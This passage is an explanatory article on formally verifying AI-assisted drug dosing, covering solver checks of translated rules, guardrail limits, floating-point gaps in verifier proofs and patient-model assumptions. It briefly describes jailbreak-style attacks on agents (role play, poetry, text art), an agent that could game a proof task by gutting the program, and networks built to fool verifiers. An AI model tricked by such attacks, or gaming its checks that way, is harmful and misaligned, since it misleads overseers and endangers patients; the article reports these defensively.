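Building the order from the record the solver checked, never from the text, would prevent this overdose. The patient would get 100 mcg, which is within the maximum even though the model recommended a different dose. But if the text recommends 600 mcg of the first drug and the record has 600 mg, the patient would get 1,000 times the recommended dose, and all three rules may allow it.

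*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with solvers, argues that using a solver as the final check preserves soundness even if a language model does the translation, while a learned judge makes soundness only probable. But the solver guarantees soundness only for the formula it receives, not for the original sentence, as the unit error shows, so the system as a whole is only as reliable as its translation.

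Translation errors are hard to count because there is rarely a correct formula to compare with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett instead had a language model translate a legal rule into logic, the logic back into English, and the English into logic again, then used a solver to check whether the two formulas were equivalent. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The formulas were equivalent for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Targeted repairs raised this to 95% in the best case.

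The two formulas can match even when the translation is unfaithful. If the model drops a condition in the first step, the English version lacks it too. A separate model compared the original rules with their English versions and classified about 16% of the pairs whose formulas matched as unrelated or contradictory, though it also makes mistakes. The rules that repair attempts failed to fix often had exceptions, or thresholds that depend on another quantity, as in rule C. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even translations that pass the check should not be used in medical devices unless an expert in formal methods has reviewed them.

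### Amazon's 99% figure

Amazon Web Services sells a system of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. Language models turn a company's policy document into coded rules, which staff can review. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic. By default, all three translations have to agree. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

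*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the system's developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example in which a chatbot tells a senior citizen that $35.40 is not enough to visit a park. The visit costs $35.75 with the senior discount, but the solver found that the visitor could get in for $35.34 by buying discounted credits, so the chatbot's answer was wrong. Two language models had accepted it.

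AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The closest match in the developers' paper is a measure they call soundness. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, with these results:

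| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were not wrong approvals ("soundness") | 1,679 of 1,689 | 99.4% |
| Decisions that were correct (accuracy in the usual sense) | 717 of 1,689 | 42.4% |
| Valid answers that the system approved | 169 of 1,131 | 14.9% |
| Other answers that the system approved | 10 of 558 | 1.8% |
| Approvals that were wrong | 10 of 179 | 5.6% |

A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on the first measure, whereas a sound method in the usual sense makes no wrong approvals at all. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining. They argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval does far more harm than passing a good answer to a person. But a clinician who sees an approved dose needs to know how often approvals are wrong, and in this test it was about one in 18. (The share would be lower if fewer of the answers had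 been faulty. Here a third were.)

Three language models acting as judges, with no solver, wrongly approved 30 answers but also approved 366 valid ones, so 7.6% of their approvals were wrong. That is not much worse than the rate for AWS's solver-based system. AWS's system was much better than two older systems at translating text into logic. It failed to do so in five of the 1,689 cases, while the older systems failed in 696 and 1,149.

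Nobody had reviewed the coded rules used in this test. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and cut wrong approvals from two to none. That is encouraging, but only 18 answers in the reviewed test should have failed, so a system that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still make no mistakes about one time in twenty. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

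AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. A verdict of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables capture, so a policy with no variable for allergies could pass a dose of a drug the patient is allergic to. Rules with exponents may be too complex for the system, which is a problem for equations that describe how a drug leaves the blood. The system only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block responses.

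### Radiology reports checked by entailment

A radiology report describes the image in its findings section and gives the diagnoses in its impression section. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the diagnoses follow from the findings. Seven models wrote the reports, using images from five collections of chest X-rays.

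1. GPT-5.2 drafted rules from clinical guidelines that define which findings are sufficient for each diagnosis, and clinicians corrected them.
2. A smaller language model turned each findings section into a list of yes-or-no facts. Anything that the section did not mention counted as "no".
3. For each diagnosis, the solver Z3 looked for a case in which the facts and rules were true but the diagnosis was false. If there was none, the diagnosis followed from the findings.

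The same check finds diagnoses that follow from the findings but are missing from the impression.

| Model | Stated diagnoses that follow from the findings | Diagnoses implied by the findings that the report states | Published "soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 42.8% | 99.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.5% | 71.1% | 98.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.6% | 54.3% | 96.5% |
| Lingshu-32B | 61.8% | 42.9% | 96.4% |
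| Lingshu-7B | 53.4% | 35.9% | 95.6% |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 24.1% | 97.0% |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 47.5% | 20.0% | 95.6% |

The soundness figures in the last column do not match the paper's own formula, which defines soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that follow from the findings. The first column of figures shows that share. The soundness figures instead fit the definition in the AWS paper, which also gives credit for every diagnosis that a model correctly left out. Llava-Vicuna-7B scores 95.6% this way, although more than half of the diagnoses it stated did not follow from its own findings.

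The researchers also used the solver to delete unsupported diagnoses, then compared the rest with the diagnosis labels in two of the collections. The share of stated diagnoses that were correct rose for every model, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. The share of true diagnoses that the reports included fell by 1 to 9 points. Some of the remaining diagnoses were wrong because a diagnosis can follow logically from a reported finding that is not in the image.

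The guarantee holds only if the findings match the image, the translation is faithful and the rules are right. Experts checked 100 translations and found no errors, which at 95% confidence allows an error rate of up to 3%. Counting unmentioned findings as absent suits radiology, where reports often leave out what is normal. In a dosing system it would be dangerous, because a patient with kidney disease would count as having healthy kidneys if the text did not mention the disease.

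### Checking what evidence a rule uses

These checks are only as reliable as the coded rules. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, introduced a way to check what kind of evidence the rules use. They demonstrated it on rules for finding harmful genetic variants. Experts label each variable by its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method, and each rule lists the labels it requires.

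In one of their examples, a rule selects variants that a database lists as causing disease, and requires clinical evidence. If an AI system replaces the database entry with a computer prediction because this improves accuracy on its training data, the validator rejects the new rule before anyone uses it. A dosing protocol could likewise require a measurement of kidney function and reject a rule that estimates it from the patient's age. The AI system must not be able to edit the labels, or it could remove the requirement.

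The software applies the rules in order and the first match decides each case, so it can record which rule that was. From a genome with 5.6 million variants, the example protocol selected 55, and a reviewer can trace each to the rule that selected it.

The check is lenient. Each required label needs only one matching variable, so a rule could combine the measured kidney function with the guess and still pass. Bouzinier and colleagues allow this because many existing rules legitimately mix kinds of evidence. The validator also doesn't check thresholds, so it would accept a limit of 100 mg per kg instead of 10. It is a proof of concept, and trials have not yet shown whether it reduces errors.

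### Why a region of embeddings is not a set of sentences

A developer can also put a small classifier in front of the language model to block dangerous questions. The competition's sentence benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues list as safeNLP, is about proofs for such classifiers. The benchmark represents each sentence as an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, and each proof covers a box around the embeddings of a query's rewritten versions. The box can miss a new paraphrase or include a sentence with a different meaning.

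Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three versions of "Can I take 20 tablets at once?" landed at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2). The box around them runs from 1 to 4 in both directions. "Can I take 2 tablets at once?" might land at (3, 2), inside the box. A proof that the classifier blocks everything in the box would also prove that it blocks this harmless question.

Most points in a box match no sentence, since there are only finitely many sentences of a given length. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, so most of it can be far from the sentences that defined it. Even a perfect filter would check only the question, so the language model could still answer a harmless question with the wrong dose.

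### Limiting what an agent can do

Some language models work as agents, which call other software to read records or place orders. Rules about these calls can be enforced without interpreting any text. For the invented drug, the ordering software could apply these:

- The agent can draft an order, but only a clinician can sign it.
- Every order gives the dose in mg, and the software takes the weight and kidney function from the patient's record.
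- No order breaks rule A, B or C.
- All orders in any 24 hours add up to at most 3,000 mg.

Without the last rule, an agent could place ten separate orders for 600 mg, each within the limit. A developer can prove that no sequence of orders breaks these rules by the same kind of induction as for repeated doses, showing that every order the software accepts keeps the total within bounds. The proof gives no protection if the agent can reach the pump without going through this software, for example with a password that lets it write directly to the database.

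Such limits matter because attackers can manipulate agents through text. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, cites a large public competition in which these attacks almost always succeeded.

### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists. According to the announcement, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here are the rules and filters that block unwanted requests. The theorem itself is narrower:

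1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives another one.
2. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". For any n this is true of some blocked prompts, since there are only finitely many shorter programs.
3. Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for a very large n. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a proved case, and output that prompt.
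4. This program would be far shorter than n bits, because it has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. That contradicts the statement it found.

So for large n, the checker cannot prove some true statements of this form. The argument adapts mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The theorem does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. The theorem would apply even to a system that refused every prompt, which no prompt could evade. A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. In one of its two cases the statement is false, so the checker's failure to prove it reveals no weakness.

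The attacks themselves are better evidence for the practical warning. They hide harmful requests in role play, poetry or pictures made of text characters. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. A dose limit in the ordering software limits the damage, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that safeguard. Under rule C, the software rejects an order for 900 mg for the 60 kg patient, whatever prompt led to it.

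## Checking that the proof covers the software that runs

A proof about the dosing network applies to a mathematical object, usually one with exact arithmetic, but the patient's dose comes from compiled code on a particular chip. The proof can fail to cover that code because the verification tool has a bug, the chip rounds its numbers, or the software around the network is wrong.

### Wrong answers from verification tools

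Verifiers are large programs, and they round too. α,β-CROWN, for example, calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. If the dosing network's first weight were 50.0000001 instead of 45, the network would exceed the limit of 2000 − 50c by 0.000002 mg at 20 mg/L. A tool that loaded the weight as a 32-bit number would store it as exactly 50 and report the limit as proved. An overdose that small would harm nobody, but a bug in the tool's code could cause it to miss a large one.

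The yearly competition exposes some of these errors. ACT, for example, received ten penalties in 2026, but a penalty does not always mean a false proof. Under the rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a tool can also lose points for reporting a violation that really exists, if another tool disputes it and the first cannot supply a valid counterexample. A hospital should worry much more about a false "proved" than a false "violated", so anyone choosing a tool should ask which kind of error it made. Agate came last, but its developer calls it an early implementation, so its results are weak evidence about established tools.

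A clean record such as Vibecheck's is weak evidence too. The organisers do not know the right answer to most questions in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns full points.

ACT includes a quick check of its calculated bounds, which runs the network on sample inputs and looks for outputs outside them. For the dosing network, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1,800 mg, so a single run that produced 1,850 mg would reveal a bug in the code that computes the bounds.

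### Questions with known answers

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of unknown answers. SoundnessBench uses networks with planted counterexamples that the usual searches rarely find. A tool that reports "proved" for a question with a planted counterexample is wrong, even if every other tool agrees. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did to show that verification is NP-complete. An ordinary logic solver can settle each puzzle independently, which also answers the question about the network.

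A developer can run a similar test on a tool before relying on it. With a first weight of 50.01, the dosing network exceeds the limit at nearly every concentration from 20 to 40 mg/L, but never by more than 0.2 mg. A tool that reports a proof that this network keeps within the limit isn't fit to support an approval.

Counterexamples also need checking, which rounding makes harder. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, but relaxing a specification can change the right answer. The original dosing network meets its limit everywhere from 0 to 40 mg/L. At 40.001 mg/L it recommends 0 mg, while the formula permits at most −0.05 mg. With an input tolerance of 0.001, one tool could correctly prove that the network meets its limit, while another could submit a counterexample that would be accepted.

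In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the stated range. They then ran the network on that input themselves, using a fixed version of the software.

- If the output broke the requirement exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could show that another tool's proof was false.
- If the output broke it only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use the result against other tools.

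Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the organisers' software also rounds numbers. A counterexample very close to the limit may still count as valid on one computer but not on another.

### Proofs that a small program can recheck

A tool that answers "proved" can also write down its reasoning in a form that another program can check. Such a record is called a proof certificate. For the dosing network it could be very short:

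- Split the range where Q switches off, at c = 20.
- Where Q is on, use the multiplier β = 25.
- Where Q is off, no multiplier is needed.

The checker confirms that the two pieces cover the whole range. It then calculates 600 − 25c − 25 × (20 − c) = 100 for one piece and checks that 200 − 5c is never negative on the other. It doesn't have to search for the split or the multiplier, so it can be far simpler than the tool that found them. But the tool has to record every piece and the checker has to recheck it, and a hard question can have tens of thousands of pieces.

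The checker can have bugs of its own unless someone proves it correct. Operating systems provide evidence that such a proof is worth doing. Linux can run small add-on programs, called BPF programs, inside its core, and a checker there can require a proof that each one is safe. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker of this kind and proves it sound. Its developers ran it alongside an unverified checker on about 64 million altered certificates. *Keel*'s checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same runs exposed five of the catalogued bugs in the unverified checker, and the developers found two of them only this way.

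For neural networks, Desmartin and colleagues' checker for Marabou could do this checking. But even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it is given. If that statement assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, it can still be false for the dose the device computes, because the device rounds.

### The order of additions

Most computers store fractions and large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision. Above 16,777,216 it cannot represent odd numbers, so the order of a sum can change the result:

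- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first sum, the 1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and parallel hardware can add them in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the rounding error in the sum. The same network can therefore recommend slightly different doses for the same patient on two machines, or even on one machine at different times.

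*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a verifier can be right about the ideal network, which has no rounding, but wrong about the deployed network, which the hardware computes with rounding. The proof applies to interval arithmetic and to more refined methods that carry symbols through the calculation. The researchers also tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently once deployed, and misled every one of them. The hardware and software environment triggers the bad behaviour in these networks, so testing in a different environment would not reveal it, whatever patient data were used.

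Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the proof still covers the ideal network rather than the deployed one. Interval arithmetic bounds the deployed result only if the tool rounds its bounds outwards and follows the order of additions that gives the most extreme result. This is practical if the device always adds in one fixed order, but fixing the order can slow down parallel hardware.

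### Leaving room for rounding

Rounding matters most where the margin is smallest. The original dosing network's margin is zero at c = 40, where both the dose and the limit are 0 mg. The arithmetic is exact there, since 40 − 40 is zero in any number format, but trained networks rarely have weights this simple. If rounding left P at 0.000002 instead of zero, the network would recommend 0.00009 mg. That amount is clinically meaningless, but it breaks the limit, so the theorem would be false for the device.

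The developer can solve this by reserving a margin for rounding error. The software could subtract 1 mg from every dose and change negative results to zero. Because the ideal network meets the limit, the deployed dose would too, as long as rounding never adds more than 1 mg. Alternatively, the developer can leave the doses unchanged and prove the stricter limit of 1999 − 50c. The network meets this limit only up to 39.8 mg/L, so higher readings would have to go to a clinician.

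Whether a 1 mg reserve is enough depends on the number format. For doses between 1,024 and 2,048 mg, a 32-bit number is off by at most 0.00006 mg after one rounding. A 16-bit number can be off by 0.5 mg, so a few steps could use up the reserve. Large intermediate values also increase the error. Near one billion, 32-bit numbers are 64 apart, so a network that computes such values on the way to a dose could be wrong by 32 mg after one step. The developer therefore needs to prove a bound on the rounding error rather than estimate it from typical doses.

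### Bounds that include rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calculates such a bound for classifiers. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. The dosing network's constant is 45, because its dose never changes by more than 45 mg for each 1 mg/L change in the reading. A reading that is off by 0.5 mg/L therefore shifts the dose by at most 22.5 mg.

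For a classifier, the relevant output is the winning class's lead over each other class. If every lead is greater than the constant times the permitted change in the input, no permitted change can alter the answer. Checking this takes milliseconds, and other researchers had already written a program that does it with exact fractions and proved the program correct.

Murray found that this verified program could still issue false certificates, because the networks it certified ran in rounded arithmetic. On normally trained networks, the failures involved image changes of about 0.000002 or less, far too small to matter. A search at the standard sizes of change found no certified test image that failed.

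The result was worse when an attacker could choose the weights. A doctored network for handwritten digits was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found failures for 24 of these certified images, and for 370 (7.9%) of those certified for a network that classifies small colour pictures. The search could have missed others. A hospital that buys a network from an outside supplier has more reason to worry about such an attack than one that trains its own.

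Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead, one that allows for the most that rounding could change the outputs anywhere in the permitted range. The new certifier rejected every image for which the search had found a failure. It also certified fewer images overall. The loss was small except on the colour pictures, where measurements from a more precise run of the network recovered most of it. A GPU method in ERAN, an older tool that also allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks.

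The method excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose computation adds rounding errors that the theory does not cover. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program issues the certificates.

Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, which *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions as promising. The device stores each quantity as a whole number of small units, such as hundredths of a milligram. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Products still have to be rounded, but by a known amount. The developer has to convert the network to this format, verify the converted version, and prove that no number gets too large to store. A 32-bit whole number of hundredths can hold a little over 21 million mg, which is ample for the doses in this example but may not be for every value inside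 a larger network.

### AI-written proofs about ordinary code

A dosing device also contains code that reads the sensor, converts units, loads the weights and sends the dose to the pump. A verifier for neural networks checks none of this code. Proving properties of such code used to take a great deal of work. For example, the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

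This changed considerably in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

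The starting point was fuzzing, in which a test program feeds a library huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned those test programs into theorems:

1. Software compiles the library and its test program into one file for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that make hidden memory errors cause a crash.
2. It combines this file with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem, which says that the program ends normally for every input under 64 megabytes.
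3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, which checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library, and the process starts again with a new theorem.

An agent could cheat at the last step by rewriting the program so that it does nothing and cannot crash. The developers therefore penalised changes to the code and audited a log of them. The process found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

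A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long. The Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Rocq checks each step. People still have to review the theorem, the test program and the models of the processor and Linux, and they have to trust Rocq and the computer it runs on.

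Other groups soon reported similar work. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. They put the proof at over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more common.

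### What the code proofs leave out

Claude's theorems establish that a program does not crash, but such a program can still give wrong results. For example, it could convert milligrams to micrograms by multiplying by 100 instead of 1,000. Some of the test programs also check results, for example that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. For a dosing device, someone would have to write equivalent checks for doses and units.

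The theorems also cover only the calls that the test program makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library for reading data. Its test program opens a source, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof that this program never crashes is correct. But if another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte source and then asks for 40 more, only 24 are left, and the library reads 16 bytes past the end of the source. A device that reads its sensor log in pieces could trigger such a bug in a "verified" library.

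Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls to a library, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs are harder because they have to cover sequences of any length.

A proof also doesn't cover errors in the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. An approver should therefore ask which file the theorem describes. A proof about a RISC-V file does not automatically apply to the same library compiled for the processor in a pump.

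### Why guards gain more than networks

Making proofs about code easier to produce helps most with guards. In the dosing example, a theorem could establish that the guard's output lies between 0 and 2000 − 50c for every 32-bit value the network might send and every concentration c from 0 to 40 mg/L. This covers everything the guard is supposed to do. The 32-bit values include "not a number", so a proof attempt would fail for the faulty guard that lets this value through. The guard is tiny compared with the libraries that Claude verified, for which OpenNET gives a typical size of 18,000 instructions.

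For a network, the same kind of proof could show that the compiled program multiplies and adds the right weights in the right order. This would help with rounding and with bugs in the surrounding code. But such a proof would also hold for the faulty network with a first weight of 55, even though its program would output an overdose. Showing that the doses stay within the limit still requires bounding the network's output, and an AI that writes proofs faster does not reduce the number of cases that a hard question splits into.

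The guard's proof depends on a model of the machine the guard runs on. The model in Anthropic's work covers programs that do one thing at a time. In a pump that runs several tasks at once, another task could overwrite the dose after the guard has checked it. Running the guard on its own small processor, the only one connected to the pump, would remove that risk.

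## Checking the assumptions about the patient and the world

A pump can run exactly the code that the developer verified and still give an overdose. The original dosing network, with a first weight of 45, keeps the patient at or below 40 mg/L if the sensor is exact and the drug spreads through 50 litres. Suppose one of these assumptions is false:

- The sensor reads 30 mg/L when the true concentration is 32. The network recommends 450 mg, which adds 9 mg/L and takes the patient to 41.
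- The sensor is right, but the drug spreads through only 40 litres. At a reading of 20, the network recommends 900 mg. This adds 22.5 mg/L instead of 18, and the patient reaches 42.5.

The theorem is still true in both cases, so rechecking the proof would reveal nothing.

Errors that are harmless alone can also add up. At a reading of 30, a sensor error of 1 mg/L would leave the patient at exactly 40, and a volume of 47 litres would leave them at 39.6. Together, the two errors would leave them at 40.6, which is over the limit. The developer therefore has to prove that the patient stays within the limit when every error is at its worst value at once.

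### How much patients differ

A proof needs fewer assumptions when the system takes more measurements. The induction for the running example works however slowly the patient clears the drug, because the system measures the concentration before each dose. Suppose the hospital saves on blood tests by calculating the concentration instead, assuming that half the drug remains after 12 hours. If 55% remains in a particular patient, the network's fourth dose raises their concentration to 40.4 mg/L.

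Real differences are much larger than that. The prescribing information for injected vancomycin gives an average half-life of 4 to 6 hours for people with normal kidneys and 7.5 days for patients without working kidneys. At the longer half-life, about 95% of the drug is still in the body after 12 hours, so the second dose in the example would already raise the patient's drug concentration to about 48 mg/L.

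Clearance can also change during treatment. The kidneys remove vancomycin, but a high level of the drug can damage them and slow the removal of later doses. Sirman and colleagues cite a report of kidney damage from the drug in 31.7% of patients in clinical practice. Similarly, Singh and colleagues note that a person's sensitivity to insulin varies over the day.

### Fitting the patient model to data

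The simplest way to estimate a patient's volume is to divide a dose by the rise in concentration it causes. If 900 mg raises the concentration by 22.5 mg/L, the volume is 40 litres. But if each of the two readings can be off by 2 mg/L, the true rise could be between 18.5 and 26.5 mg/L, and the volume between 34 and 49 litres. More measurements narrow this range if their errors are independent.

A model can fit the data well even when part of the model is wrong. A sensor that always reads 2 mg/L too low still gives the correct rise in concentration, and so the correct volume. A laboratory test of the same blood would reveal the sensor's error.

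The developer should then test the model on patients whose data were not used to fit it. If the model is itself a trained network, accurate predictions for new patients are still not enough, because a proof about dosing depends on what would happen if the dose were different, and ordinary records may not contain that information.

Namazi and Shakeri used simulated patients to measure how misleading such records can be. In ordinary runs, more insulin was followed by higher glucose (correlation about 0.45), because the controller gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising. When the researchers changed the insulin themselves, more insulin was followed by lower glucose (correlation about −0.9). In the ordinary runs, each extra unit of background insulin appeared to raise glucose by 65.5 mg/dL, but the controlled changes showed that it lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. A network trained on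 the ordinary runs can learn that insulin raises glucose and still predict well, as long as nobody changes how the insulin is given.

Building physiology into the network helps. *PMB-NN* (2026) combined a network with equations for how the body handles glucose, then compared it with other models. One test added a correction dose of insulin and checked whether the forecast fell. These are the results at the largest dose tested:

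| Model | Median share of forecasts that moved the right way |
|---|---|
| Physiological equations alone | 100% |
| PMB-NN (equations and network) | 85% |
| Convolutional network | 71% |
| Transformer | 41% |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 11% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 1% |

The equations scored 100% because their form fixes the direction of the effect. In another test, nearly every forecast from all six models rose correctly when the patient ate extra carbohydrate, so a developer who had tested only carbohydrate would have passed every model.

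A model can correctly predict that insulin lowers glucose but still get the size of the drop wrong. A 2-unit correction dose lowered PMB-NN's median glucose forecast for an hour later by 3.90 mg/dL. Adding 2 units instead to the input for insulin already active in the body lowered the forecast by only 0.36 mg/dL. A proof that relied on the second response would imply that large doses of insulin are almost harmless.

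*SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) describes another learned glucose model in which extra insulin first raises the predicted glucose and then lowers it. The paper warns against reading this as cause and effect, because only about a third of the correction doses in the data were isolated from other events. A trial that deliberately varies doses within safe limits would give stronger evidence. Tests in a simulator, like those of Namazi and Shakeri, show only whether a network has learned the simulator's version of the patient.

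### Proving the limit for a range of patients

Since no estimate is exact, the developer should prove the limit for every plausible value. If the drug spreads through V litres, the limit becomes

f(c) ≤ V × (40 − c)

The smallest volume is the worst case. The original network meets this limit for any volume of 45 litres or more, so the proof covers a patient with 48 litres as well as one with 50. To cover 40 litres, the developer would have to lower the first weight to 40.

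A wide range of possible volumes can make the requirements impossible to meet. Suppose the patient has none of the drug in their blood, and the dose must bring the concentration to at least 20 mg/L for treatment to work, but no more than 40 mg/L. If volumes range from 40 to 60 litres, the dose must be at least 60 × 20 = 1,200 mg and at most 40 × 40 = 1,600 mg. If they range from 25 to 60 litres, the dose must be at least 1,200 mg and at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 mg, and no network can meet both limits. The system then needs more information about the individual patient.

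Making V an input of the network would help, but the limit would then contain the product V × c, which tools for linear requirements cannot handle directly. The developer can avoid this product by dividing patients into groups by volume, for example 40 to 45 litres, and proving the limit for the smallest volume in each group.

*Vancomycert* models an oral dose with fixed rates of absorption and elimination, so the solver's result also covers only one set of values. If a patient's elimination rate were half the paper's value of 3.5, each dose would produce a peak about 32% higher. The largest dose permitted for someone with none of the drug in their blood would then raise their level to 39.6, above the ceiling of 30. The developer could instead run the solver once with the slowest elimination, the fastest absorption and the smallest volume, since that combination produces the highest peak.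 Vehicle reads these values when it compiles the specification, so the specification itself doesn't have to be rewritten.

### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

Some assumptions will fail anyway, so the system should check them during treatment.

| Assumption | Check during treatment | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are in the operating range | Test every reading before using it | A wrong reading that looks normal |
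| The sensor is accurate to 2 mg/L | Compare it with a laboratory test | A fault that starts between tests |
| The drug spreads through 50 litres | Compare the rise after each dose with the expected rise | Differences smaller than the sensor error |
| The patient gets the drug from nowhere else | Search the medication record | A dose that nobody recorded |
| The pump delivers the recommended dose | Compare the pump's log with the drug left in the syringe | A leak after the syringe |

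For a patient who has had none of the drug, the original network recommends 1,400 mg. This dose should raise the concentration to 28 mg/L, so the volume check tests whether the sensor reads between 26 and 30. If the patient's volume were 40 litres, the concentration would reach 35 and the sensor would read at least 33. The system would detect the problem while the concentration was still below 40 mg/L. If it made its first check at a reading of 20, the patient would already have had the overdose.

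If the sensor reads 30 or less, the true concentration is at most 32 and the volume is at least 1,400/32 = 43.75 litres. The check cannot rule out a volume of 44 litres, so the proof has to cover it. If a developer proves the limit only for 50 litres, a patient with a volume of 44 litres can pass the check without being covered by the proof.

Some assumptions are about quantities that no sensor measures. Singh and colleagues' insulin controller estimates the insulin in the blood and its remaining effect from glucose readings alone. If the errors were normally distributed and the controller updated its estimates every five minutes, the glucose error would exceed the theorem's three-standard-deviation bound about once every 31 hours. The researchers also calculate the bound using population-average parameters, so an unusual patient could have larger errors.

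When a check fails, the system should stop giving doses that depend on the proof and call a clinician. Reducing the network's doses may not be enough, because the alarm does not show whether the sensor or the assumed volume is wrong. A laboratory test can determine which. If the sensor is right and the patient's volume is 46 litres, the original network's proof covers the patient and treatment can resume. If the volume is 40 litres, the patient needs a different network with its own proof.

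### When no firm bound exists

For some errors nobody can name a worst case. A patient may absorb, store or clear a drug in a way that no model predicts, and a range wide enough to cover everyone would leave no useful dose. Conformal prediction replaces the firm bound with one that holds at a chosen rate. For the dosing system it would work like this:

1. Collect n patients like those the system will treat, and use one dose from each.
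2. For each patient, subtract the concentration that the model predicted from the one that a laboratory measured. This is the patient's score.
3. Choose a failure rate α, for example 0.05.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let q be the score in place k, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".

The next patient's score then satisfies

P(score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 patients and α = 0.05, k is 95. The new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than q. This argument doesn't require equations for the body or an assumption that errors follow a bell curve. With fewer than 19 patients at this α, k is larger than n and there is no bound. A failure rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 patients.

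If q were 3 mg/L, the developer could require a predicted concentration of at most 37 mg/L, which gives f(c) ≤ 1850 − 50c. A solver can check this bound as before. The original network meets the bound only for c up to 18 mg/L.

The formula relies on exchangeability, meaning that the n + 1 scores are equally likely in any order. This assumption fails if the system moves to a hospital with more kidney patients. It can also fail if the developer retrains the network, because different doses may produce different errors. The hospital then has to collect new scores.

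Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is limited in several ways:

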